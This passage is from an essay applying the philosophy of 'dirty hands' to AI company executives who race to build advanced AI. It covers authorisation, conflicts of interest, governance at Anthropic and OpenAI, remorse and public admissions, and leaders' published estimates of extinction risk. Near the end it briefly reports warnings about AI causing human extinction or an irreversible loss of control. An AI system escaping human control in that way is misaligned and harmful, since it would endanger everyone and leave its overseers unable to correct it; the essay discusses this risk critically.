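| Stop when the threat recedes | Nothing outweighs its duty any longer | Racing no longer lowers the total risk |
| Apologise to people it harms and compensate them | They suffered for other people's benefit | Paying for harm makes companies more careful |

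Some of these duties can exist without even a weak remainder. In an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, a coach rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach should still talk to Belinda and help her improve, though nobody has wronged her. So an AI company that offers help to workers who lose their jobs isn't necessarily admitting that it wronged them.

The two kinds of reason can also lead to different decisions. Suppose A's system disables the computers of a hospital in a rich city and does $10 million of damage. If $10 million would save more lives by paying for malaria treatment in a poor country, a consequentialist has a reason to send it there, at least if this wouldn't make companies more careless. But if there is a weak remainder, the hospital has a claim to the money because it is the one A harmed.

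They can differ about honesty too. Suppose A could raise more money by playing down its own estimate of the danger, and would otherwise lose ground to its careless rival. A consequentialist might tell it to keep quiet. A weak remainder doesn't settle whether A may do so, because a strong enough reason could outweigh the duty to explain, just as a strong enough reason outweighed the duty not to impose the risk. But A would then have wronged the public twice, and would owe them an explanation for the silence as well as for the race.

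Punishing A's leaders simply for racing is the demand that seems to need a strong remainder. Walzer thought politicians with dirty hands should face a penalty, but Nick and de Wijze quote the political theorist Tamar Meisels, who thinks it is "simply wrong" to punish people for doing what we would have wanted them to do. If A was right to race, her objection is hard to answer. But it doesn't apply to leaders who hid test results or took avoidable risks, because the case for racing never justified those things.

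## Whether a company executive can have dirty hands

Walzer's two politicians hold public office or are running for it, and most of the philosophers who followed him also wrote about politicians. Amodei, Altman and Musk run companies. You could agree that a justified racer wrongs the people it puts at risk and still deny that a chief executive can have dirty hands, for four reasons:

1. People with dirty hands act for a public that has authorised them. Nobody has authorised AI executives.
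2. They do wrong to protect a community because protecting it is their job. An executive's job is to run a company.
3. They do not act for personal gain. AI executives are making fortunes.
4. They cannot avoid the choice. Executives can resign.

If these reasons are good, an AI executive who appeals to necessity is just a businessman who endangers the public.

### Dirty hands outside politics

None of the four conditions for having dirty hands mentions public office. Jim, who has to decide whether to shoot one villager to save nineteen, is only a visitor to the town. Walzer conceded in 1973 that we can get our hands dirty in private life, and sometimes should, though he thought politics raised the problem most dramatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites the philosopher Michael Stocker, who rejects the restriction to politics because he thinks dirty hands have much in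 common with other moral conflicts.

Eggert agrees that dirty hands can occur wherever moral duties conflict. One of her examples is Wolfgang Daschner, Frankfurt's deputy police chief. In 2002 he ordered his subordinates to threaten a kidnapper with torture because he feared an 11-year-old boy was about to die. Daschner was a public official but not a political leader.

Walzer later tied the idea much more closely to political communities. He wrote that individuals may attack only their attackers, even to save their own lives, whereas communities in an emergency seem to have "larger prerogatives". He admitted he could not fully explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp could appeal to necessity just as plausibly. Even Walzer's strict version does not always require a government, since he has reluctantly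 allowed that a group without a state might be justified in using terrorism against a genocide.

AI executives are not much like Walzer's individual, since they say they are protecting everybody, not just themselves. But they do so by endangering everybody, and we normally leave such decisions to governments. An executive can have dirty hands in principle, but it is harder to say whether someone without public authority can be justified in doing this particular wrong.

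### "No one. Honestly, no one"

In November 2025 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and that this was one reason he had always wanted regulation.

Several philosophers think citizens share in their leaders' guilt because they authorise those leaders to act. Dennis Thompson writes that a politician with dirty hands acts "not only for us, but with our consent". Martin Hollis says that when politicians' hands get dirty, "so do ours". David Archard bases a similar view on a division of labour, in which citizens give politicians the job of governing along with its special duties and permissions.

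The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that authorising somebody to do a job does not authorise every way of doing it. If you hire a debt collector, you have not agreed to the torture of the debtor, even if nothing else will get your money back. Politicians with dirty hands have often broken the law or the promises that got them elected. Citizens also disagree with each other, and those who think the act was wrong can hardly have consented to it.

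These objections weaken the distinction between politicians and executives. If voters rarely consent to the particular wrong, its justification can't depend on their consent, and it matters less that an executive lacks the public's consent. But voters have still given the politician authority to make decisions of that general kind, and they can remove a politician who makes them badly. The public has not given the head of an AI company any such authority and cannot vote them out.

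People can sometimes act rightly without authority. If you find an injured stranger on an empty road, you may take someone else's car to drive them to hospital, because the owner isn't there to ask and an ambulance would come too late. If the ambulance does arrive, you have to let the crew take over. AI leaders, by contrast, have had time to ask the public. Altman proposed his AI project to Musk in 2015, more than ten years ago.

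Amodei can answer that he has asked for regulation and that American policymakers have mostly refused. This is only a partial defence, because a legislature that declines to regulate AI has not asked a company to risk its citizens' lives. But its refusal makes it less likely that anyone with authority will stop the careless rival, and a careful company may then be the only protection left.

A leader therefore has to show that it was necessary both to put people at risk and to decide this without them. Usurpation means taking a decision that belongs to somebody else, so a leader who was right about the risk is still a usurper if they could have let a public authority decide and didn't.

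The lack of authorisation may also increase the leader's share of the responsibility. If Thompson and Hollis are right, citizens bear some of the blame for what their ministers do. They bear none for a company they never authorised, so more of the blame falls on the leader and on those who chose to support the company. By Hollis's reasoning, Anthropic's investors and staff share the blame with Amodei.

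### What an AI executive's job is

Walzer says that protecting the community is "what political leaders are for". He is appealing to role morality, the idea that some social roles have their own duties and permissions. A lawyer, for example, has to keep a client's secrets. If politicians are permitted to do terrible things because of their role, executives are not, since their role is different.

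The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that a role can justify so much. A role creates moral duties only if general morality supports it, so a Mafia hit man has no duty to murder informers, even though that is his job. General morality can also override a role's genuine duties in an emergency. In the Tarasoff case, a counsellor in California learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, but the client killed her anyway. A court later held that the counsellor should also have warned her or her family.

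In that emergency, a deeper duty to protect life overrode the duties of the counsellor's role. Walzer's argument requires the reverse, that the politician's role override the deeper duty not to kill innocent people. If roles cannot do this, politicians' justification must come from what will happen if they fail to act. That justification applies to anybody who can prevent the disaster, including an executive.

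Eggert puts less emphasis on the politician's role, but she suspects that politicians have to give special weight to what happens to their community because they represent it. By the same reasoning, an executive would owe special concern to shareholders, employees and customers. That would make an executive less suited than a politician to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

Some AI companies have tried to make serving the public part of an executive's job. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm took the same legal form in October 2025.

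So a chief executive who gives up profit to protect the public may be doing what the job requires. But the companies wrote these job descriptions themselves. If you started a security firm whose charter said it protected your street, your neighbours could hold you to that, but you would not have the authority of the police. Anthropic's charter similarly adds to what its leaders owe the public without giving them permission to endanger it. The filing, as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but that is the company's opinion of its own founders and does little to justify such permission.

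### What the founders stand to gain

Eggert says that people with dirty hands do not act for personal gain. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs, doubts that Anthropic's leaders meet this condition. In RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, he argues that the company's moral warnings match its commercial interests so closely that they deserve scrutiny. He adds that strict regulation would suit a rich company like Anthropic, because smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

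Leaders who profit from racing can still be sincere about their moral reasons for it, just as firefighters are paid and still mean to put out the fire. Profit would undermine the leaders' claim to dirty hands only if they would have raced just as hard without dangerous rivals.

Anthropic's founders have a lot to gain. The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Each of the seven founders had about 240 million shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) valued that stake at $14 billion before the offering. At the closing price on November 30, it would have been worth about $25.5 billion.

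The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. Each would still have about $5 billion at the November 30 price, and the filing calls the pledge "voluntary, revocable", as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out. The pledge is some evidence against greed. But the gift would grow with the share price, so even a founder who cared only about charity would have a reason to want the company to grow.

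We can learn more from cases in which safety costs money, but they are surprisingly hard to find. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9% that day (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A founder who still had 240 million shares would have gained about $3.5 billion. The delay plainly did not scare investors away, though it may not have caused the rise and may yet lose Anthropic business.

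*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, gives two more examples. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. It also chose not to build image and video generators, to keep its computing power for research and safety. Limiting access to Mythos Preview is better evidence of restraint, because the company had already built the model and could have sold it more widely. Not building the generators may simply be good business if the research leads to more profitable products.

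Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing. On his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This is a commercial version of the racing argument. Amodei warns in his essays that worse developers could endanger the world, while the company warns investors in the filing that other developers could take its business. Both warnings may be true, but only the danger to the world could justify putting people at risk.

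Altman has a different conflict of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company's restructuring, says he has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. One is Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its director Adam D'Angelo also own shares in Cerebras. Even if OpenAI needs that many chips to race, that doesn't explain why its leaders should own part of the company selling them.

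### Whether anyone can overrule them

Mixed motives would matter less if people with nothing to gain could stop the company. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for this reason. The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors.

However, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic also uses an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its board nominating committee. KSL says most companies on the exchange must have an independent nominating committee.

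Before the offering, the Trust lacked a majority on the board because one of its four seats was empty. The Trust and the shareholders had each chosen three of the sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the trustees choose their own successors and that the agreement governing the Trust is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly how someone might dissolve the Trust.

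The law scholar Kevin Frazier calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier thinks this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He also hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

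The founders' special share has a good purpose. Without it, investors would have more power over the company, and they might care less about safety. But protecting the founders from investors does not make them answerable to the public. In February 2026 Amodei said that power over AI had become concentrated in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him somewhat uncomfortable (Fortune, 2026). Luck may explain why Anthropic grew so fast, but the company deliberately arranged the founders' 50.1% later that year.

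At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its safety committee can also block a model that meets the company's safety thresholds. Formally, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

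OpenAI's board had the formal power to fire its chief executive, but it couldn't keep him out. It fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned four days later, after staff revolted and investors put pressure on the company. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety, so we still don't know whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But Altman's quick return suggests that a board may struggle to stop a release that staff and investors want.

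Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares the two companies with Google, which has an ordinary for-profit structure. The study, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that all three resolve any tension between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". In her view, the enormous cost of building AI pushes them in the same direction, whatever their legal form. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

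The pressure is real, but "any tension" is too strong if Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview. Lévesque's evidence better supports her more cautious claim that it is unclear whether the companies have the right incentives. Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour, because a leader who sincerely believes the racing argument needs a great deal of money to stay at the front, and so will usually make the same decisions as a greedy one. We can tell them apart only when a company turns down money it could safely have taken, or takes money it doesn't need for its mission.

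### Staying to limit the damage

Politicians can resign too, so the freedom to leave doesn't by itself rule out dirty hands. If Amodei resigned, he might keep his own hands clean without making anyone else safer, because Anthropic would still have six other founders and, according to Mowshowitz, $131 billion even before the share offering. He could not easily close the company either, since the founders control their special share by majority vote and he has only one of the seven votes.

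Philosophers of war have discussed similar choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor Tadros thinks you may join a war you know to be unjust if you can help your side fight with more restraint. The entry expresses doubt that one soldier could prevent enough harm to make up for the killing his officers would order him to do. A chief executive has a better chance of changing how the company behaves, but that also gives them less right to blame the pressure to obey.

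Sometimes a leader has to continue a wrong for a while to end it. A new president who inherits an unjust war might keep troops in the field during a withdrawal to give civilians time to reach safety. Philosophers call this extrication. An AI executive could make the same argument for staying in the race, but only while actually working to end it.

Even a leader who should not be racing can be right to take precautions. Cécile Fabre argues that a state planning an unjust war may be justified in spying on a suspected military site if this reveals that the site is civilian and the state then spares it. She calls this a "second best" justification, and thinks the spying remains tainted because the state should not be planning the war. Similarly, a company with no good reason to race ought to carry out safety tests, but the tests would not justify the race.

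### Dirty hands, usurpation or ordinary wrongdoing

An executive who says that racing was necessary could be right, could have taken a decision that belonged to the public, or could be using necessity as a cover for making money. Different evidence would support each description:

| | Full dirty hands | Usurpation | Ordinary commercial wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader did | Imposed a necessary risk when no public authority could or would make the decision | Took a decision that a public authority could have made, even if racing lowered the risk | Imposed risk for profit and blamed rivals |
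| Evidence about danger | Outsiders confirm that the rival was worse and that racing lowered the total risk | The same evidence, or at least a careful and honest estimate | The company races just as hard when rivals slow down or become safer |
| Evidence about power | The leader seeks binding public rules and obeys them | The leader resists or evades public control | The leader supports rules only when they hurt competitors more |
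| Evidence about money | The leader gives up large profits when safety requires it | The leader may do this too | The company drops precautions when they become expensive |

A usurper does not have to be greedy. Someone could give all their money away, lower the risk of catastrophe and still wrong the public by refusing to let it decide. A leader might also be both a usurper and a profiteer.

Amodei has good evidence against the charge of usurpation. His November essay, as ABC News describes it, calls for mandatory outside testing and for blocking models that become too capable without matching improvements in safety. Sheehan would say that such rules protect Anthropic from smaller firms, but they could also stop Anthropic's own next model. The founders' voting power counts against Amodei, though less heavily, because it mainly limits investors. His public record therefore fits full dirty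 hands better than the alternatives, provided that Anthropic lowers the total risk, which nobody has shown.

Altman's case is harder to judge. OpenAI accepted an agreement with California's attorney general that gave the Foundation's safety committee the power to block models, which is evidence against usurpation. But his outside investments make it difficult to dismiss the profit motive. We can't say how much the agreement restrains him until the committee blocks a lucrative model or lets a dangerous one through.

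Musk has the most to explain about power. He objected to DeepMind because he feared concentrated power, yet SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, went public under an arrangement that concentrated control in his hands, according to Ya Libnan. Hassabis ran DeepMind inside a company that other people controlled, so he had less opportunity to usurp power. The executives above him bear much of the responsibility for Google's decision to race.

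A leader can also move from one column of the table to another. Suppose Anthropic is justified in racing today because no government is willing to take charge. If Congress then created a capable regulator and Anthropic hid its most dangerous model from the regulator, Amodei would become a usurper even if he still understood the risks better, like the driver who refuses to hand over the patient when the ambulance arrives.

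## What leaders with dirty hands should feel and admit

If racing is justified but still wrongs the people it puts at risk, the head of company A has a wrong to feel bad about and to admit. Philosophers have written much more about the feeling than about the admission. Nick observes in *Do Dirty Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations* that they have concentrated on how officials with dirty hands ought to feel and on what dirty hands mean for democracy.

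### Regret, agent-regret, guilt and tragic remorse

In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident on the news can feel *regret*, which the philosopher Sussman (2014) explains has nothing to do with the driver's special part in it. The driver also feels what Williams called *agent-regret*, because he was the one who did it. Williams wrote, in a remark quoted by the legal scholar Voyiakis, that there is "something special about his relation to the happening", which remains even when we know that he was not at fault.

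*Guilt* includes the belief that you are to blame. The driver would have reason to feel guilty if he had been reading a text message when he hit the child.

None of these feelings quite suits someone who knowingly did wrong and was right to do it. In *Tragic-Remorse* (2005), De Wijze therefore proposed a fourth, *tragic remorse*. People who feel it feel compromised and dirtied, and they recognise the harm they did in choosing the lesser evil, but they do not think they are bad people (De Wijze, *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, 2022). In Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, Captain Vere orders the hanging of a sailor who has accidentally killed the man who falsely accused him. De Wijze argues in *Punishing "Dirty Hands"* (2018) that the order was justified but also a grave injustice, and that Vere was right to be disturbed by it for the rest of his life.

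Most hard choices don't call for anything so strong. De Wijze gives the example of a parent who promises to take a child to the park but breaks the promise because somebody else is very ill. The parent should feel regret, but can make up for it with another walk and an ice cream.

Suppose A's system shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Each feeling would suit a different person or a different version of the story:

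| Feeling | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Regret | A stranger who reads about the death |
| Agent-regret | A's chief executive, if nobody could have foreseen the failure |
| Guilt | A's chief executive, if she skipped a safety test to release the system sooner |
| Tragic remorse | A's chief executive, if she knew the danger but had to release the system to keep a worse company from taking the lead |

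*Cousins of Regret*, a paper on the psychology of these feelings, disputes that they are very deeply different. But the beliefs that go with them matter when a leader speaks in public. A chief executive who says "we regret this death" has said only what a stranger could say. Leaders who have warned of a catastrophe can't treat one as the lorry driver treats his accident, because they foresaw it. They needn't wait for a catastrophe before they feel anything, since they are already putting people at risk.

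But tragic remorse may be too comfortable for these leaders. De Wijze attributes dirty hands to other people's wrongdoing, so a founder who feels tragic remorse may mostly be blaming his rivals. Vere had no part in the false accusation that led to the killing, but if starting an AI company was reckless, its founder should feel some ordinary guilt as well.

### Walzer's three models

Walzer wants the decent candidate to make the deal with the ward boss *because* he has scruples about it. He makes a similar point about the politician who orders the torture, whose willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it.

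We need evidence like this because a ruthless politician would have ordered the torture too. Nick (2019) adds that tragic remorse helps people understand what morality requires of them and deliberate properly, and makes their behaviour intelligible to others. But we can't observe guilt directly, and a ruthless politician who knows we are looking for it can fake it. The candidate's behaviour before the deal is better evidence. He puts off his aides when they remind him of the offer and refuses to work out how much it would help him, and he could lose the election as a result.

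Walzer compares three accounts of what happens to leaders after they dirty their hands. Machiavelli's ruler gives up his goodness in the hope of power and glory, which he gets only if he does bad things well, whatever his intentions. Walzer suspects that the ruler feels no anguish and just enjoys his glory.

Weber's politician is a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul to do good in a violent world, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer calls him a "suffering servant". Nobody else can tell how much he suffers, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". We therefore suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, and Walzer says we are often wrong, but not always.

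Walzer finds the third account the most attractive. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists kill for their cause and are ready to die for it, and they think their execution will wash their hands clean. Walzer finds this extreme, but he likes the idea that a particular crime has a particular penalty, because we then have to think about how bad the crime was. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. He also mentions a much milder penance from the fourth century, when Basil the Great, bishop of Caesarea, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps stay away from communion for three years.

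An AI executive could most easily become Machiavelli's ruler. If advanced AI cures diseases and nothing terrible happens, the people who built it will be rich and admired, and most of us will forget the risk they took with our lives.

Amodei sounds more like Weber's politician when he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", or says that he is deeply uncomfortable with his own power. He may well be sincere, but he is also deciding for himself how much he should suffer for any wrong he has done. If Anthropic's founders meant their pledge to give away 80% of their shares as a penance, they too set their own penance, because they chose the amount and can change their minds.

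Camus's account is the hardest to apply because racing is a series of acts. His assassins kill and then accept punishment, but an executive who did penance and then trained a more dangerous model would be treating the penance as permission to continue. A penalty meant to settle the matter would have to wait until the company stopped racing.

### Who could impose a penalty

Walzer thought that only a priest could punish politicians for having dirty hands, largely because they act in an official capacity. Executives don't have that protection, and courts can fine or imprison them. But courts can punish them only for breaking a law, and it would be unfair to apply a law passed after they raced.

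The usual reasons for punishing people don't apply here either, as de Wijze explains. Deterrence makes no sense if we would want the next good leader to do the same thing, and someone who did what they ought to have done deserves praise. The philosopher Neil Levy concludes that we should never punish people for having dirty hands. De Wijze thinks this leaves the victims without proper acknowledgment, and offers three other reasons:

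- **Catharsis.** Punishment lets people admit publicly what they did, atone for it and feel clean again.
- **Recognition.** Punishment shows that we understand the evil the victims suffered.
- **Causal responsibility.** People should answer for terrible things they helped to cause, even if they did not intend them.

Recognition is the best of these reasons for punishment, but a full public admission might achieve it without punishment. Catharsis mostly benefits the wrongdoer, so it is an odd reason to imprison anyone. Causal responsibility seems too broad a reason, since it could also justify punishing Williams's lorry driver. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks instead to tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, and to restorative justice for ways to respond to people like the driver without blaming them.

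Walzer saw another difficulty with punishing people for having dirty hands. We can't do it without dirtying our own, so somebody would then have to punish us, and somebody else would have to punish them. De Wijze finds it implausible that everyone in a democracy should permanently deserve punishment, but he doesn't know how to avoid this conclusion.

One way to avoid it is to choose a milder penalty. Imprisoning someone for doing the right thing would be a serious wrong, but taking away their job, voting control or public honours usually isn't. Walzer suggests that there would be fewer lies if we denied "power and glory" to the greatest liars. We could likewise refuse to celebrate AI leaders as heroes and expect them to give up their special powers when the emergency ends. This would hurt a leader who had raced for glory more than one who had raced to protect others.

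Shame could be part of that penalty, but it has to be about the right thing. Unlike guilt, which people feel about what they have done, shame is about what they are. If the public treats every AI leader as a monster, leaders who feel guilty will have good reason to hide it, and those who don't will have nothing to lose by racing harder.

### Whether leaders have to suffer

In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris (2019) argues that philosophers have made too much of anguish. He calls their view the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis and links it to what the historian Tony Judt called our "cult of contrition". If good politicians have to suffer whenever they dirty their hands, they may gradually stop noticing what they are doing, or leave politics. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017 because he felt torn between his political role and living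 as a faithful Christian.

Tillyris prefers Hoerderer, the Communist leader in Sartre's play, who lies when he must. Hoerderer knows that politics does moral harm, but he is calm about it because he wants to do what his position requires. Tillyris still insists that good politicians should acknowledge the moral harm their acts do, but denies that they have to suffer over it.

This is persuasive, and it matters for AI companies because a race could easily drive out the people who worry most. If troubled executives resign, demanding anguish from leaders will leave worse people in charge. But calm leaders are risky too. Williams thought that politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary are the most likely to refuse when they aren't. An executive who is entirely at ease with racing may not notice when it stops being necessary.

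So a leader can be calm, provided that they keep in mind the harm and risk they cause. We should be suspicious of leaders who talk a lot about their guilt, because such talk is easy and can even become a form of self-admiration. The racing argument depends on the leader being better than their rivals, and a leader who feels terrible about the risks may take that feeling as proof that they are. Walzer wanted the candidate with scruples to be the one who makes the deal, and by this reasoning the most anguished founder should build the most powerful AI.

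Guilt also doesn't repair harm by itself. Vere's distress lasted for the rest of his life but did nothing for Billy Budd. A leader's guilt helps the people at risk only if it changes how the leader treats them.

### Reading two admissions

Leaders make a meaningful admission when they say what they did wrong and whom they wronged, and then change their conduct. If they don't specify the wrong, they can decide later what they were admitting to, and nobody in particular is entitled to a reply unless they identify the people they wronged.

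A leader who is justified in racing, and would do it again, can still reasonably be asked to change their conduct. They can keep racing and still change a great deal, for example by removing risks that the race doesn't require.

The fullest acknowledgment so far may be in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic writes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. It says that competition and lack of time affect how well it can treat Claude and the rest of the world, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

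Anthropic might have offered the excuse that its competitors leave it no choice, but the word "regardless" rules that out. Still, Anthropic doesn't say what it is responsible for. The passage comes from a section on Claude's wellbeing, and Anthropic doesn't say there that it is exposing billions of people to a risk of death without their consent. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of that section, was much plainer in his own essay, where he said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

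Anthropic then apologizes to Claude. It says that its methods could have serious costs for Claude, if Claude is the kind of being whose interests matter morally, and adds, "to whatever extent we are contributing unnecessarily to those costs, we apologize." Anthropic has named a possible victim here, and it has also changed its conduct. It lets some models end conversations with abusive users, has promised to preserve the models it releases for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases, and has committed to interviewing them when it retires them.

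However, the word "unnecessarily" excludes the harms that matter most for dirty hands. Anyone should apologise for harm they didn't need to cause, but someone with dirty hands also has to answer for the harm they *did* need to cause. Anthropic's apology is as if Walzer's politician apologised only for the torture he ordered after the prisoner had revealed where the bombs were.

Anthropic also admits in the constitution that parts of its current thinking may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect". This admission is useful, but it covers mistakes the company might discover later, not a wrong it knows it is doing now. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He would like Anthropic to promise to consult Amanda Askell, the document's main author, and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the constitution, and to say publicly if it overrides either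 of them. That promise would give the admission some practical effect.

Amodei's admission of "many mistakes" in November 2026 is weaker, because he doesn't name the mistakes or say who was harmed. A reader can't tell whether he means a badly timed release or something that put lives at risk.

Just before that, Amodei comes closer to admitting to dirty hands when he concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Anthropic causes this harm by succeeding, so the harm would remain even if the company made no mistakes. But he calls it a "tension" rather than a wrong, and doesn't say whom it endangers. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, which would make the builders more responsible for what happens.

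His conduct is better than his admission. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators embedded in the company, and he announces further voluntary steps in the same essay. But he presents these steps as a demonstration of his principles, not as something Anthropic owes the people it puts at risk. The difference matters because a company can stop demonstrating its principles whenever it likes, but if it owes people these steps, they have grounds to complain when it stops.

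A full admission from company A might be quite short: "Our system could kill you. You did not agree to this risk, and we had no right to accept it for you. We think you would be in more danger if we stopped alone, and we will show you why. We will remove every risk we can, and we will stop when our reasons no longer hold." A's lawyers would probably advise against publishing this, because anyone the system later harmed could quote it in court. That legal risk would also make the admission more believable than an expression of regret.

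## Stating the risk of extinction while building the technology

The admission imagined for company A began, "Our system could kill you." AI leaders have said something close to this for years, and some of them give a probability. It is hard to think of another industry whose chief executives estimate the chance that their own products will cause a catastrophe while continuing to develop them.

### What the leaders have said

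On May 30, 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date. Two months earlier, Musk, who started xAI that year, had signed a letter calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems, as Serazio (2026) recalls in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

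Since then, some leaders have given figures for the risk. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports what Amodei, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai have said, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports Altman's answer.

| Leader | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | February 2024 | Above zero | "Doom" | None given |
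| Pichai | 2025 | "Actually pretty high" | "Doom" | None given |
| Musk | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | "Doom" | None given |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Altman | September 2026 | No figure, but even 10% would be "unacceptable" | Human extinction | By the end of the decade |

The interviewer had asked Amodei for the chance that AI destroys humanity, but he gave a 25% chance that things go really, really badly, which could happen without everyone dying. He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". These figures leave no room for outcomes in between, so he was probably speaking loosely. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%.

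Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". People may accept that risk for themselves, but Musk's company is also accepting it for everyone else.

Altman has been the most reluctant to give a number. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he said in July that AI probably won't kill us all. In September, when an interviewer asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. He also told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is OK. If nobody can estimate the risk, Altman can't know that it is below 10%, so he can't rule out that OpenAI is already taking a gamble he calls unacceptable.

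### What Coxon and Hubinger said

The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that those developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, but he gave no probability. His resignation post had more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

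Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could but still had no plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction but found the pace "frankly terrifying". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

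Hubinger's figure is his own, not Anthropic's, but it still matters when we judge Amodei, because recklessness depends on the evidence a person should have had. If the person in charge of alignment research says there is no plan, the chief executive has that evidence, whatever his own estimate is.

Coxon also accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding phrases for the press while expressing fear elsewhere. This is one former employee's account, but if it is true, the public has been getting a weaker warning than the executives' colleagues have.

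### What such a number means

People in the industry call these figures "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

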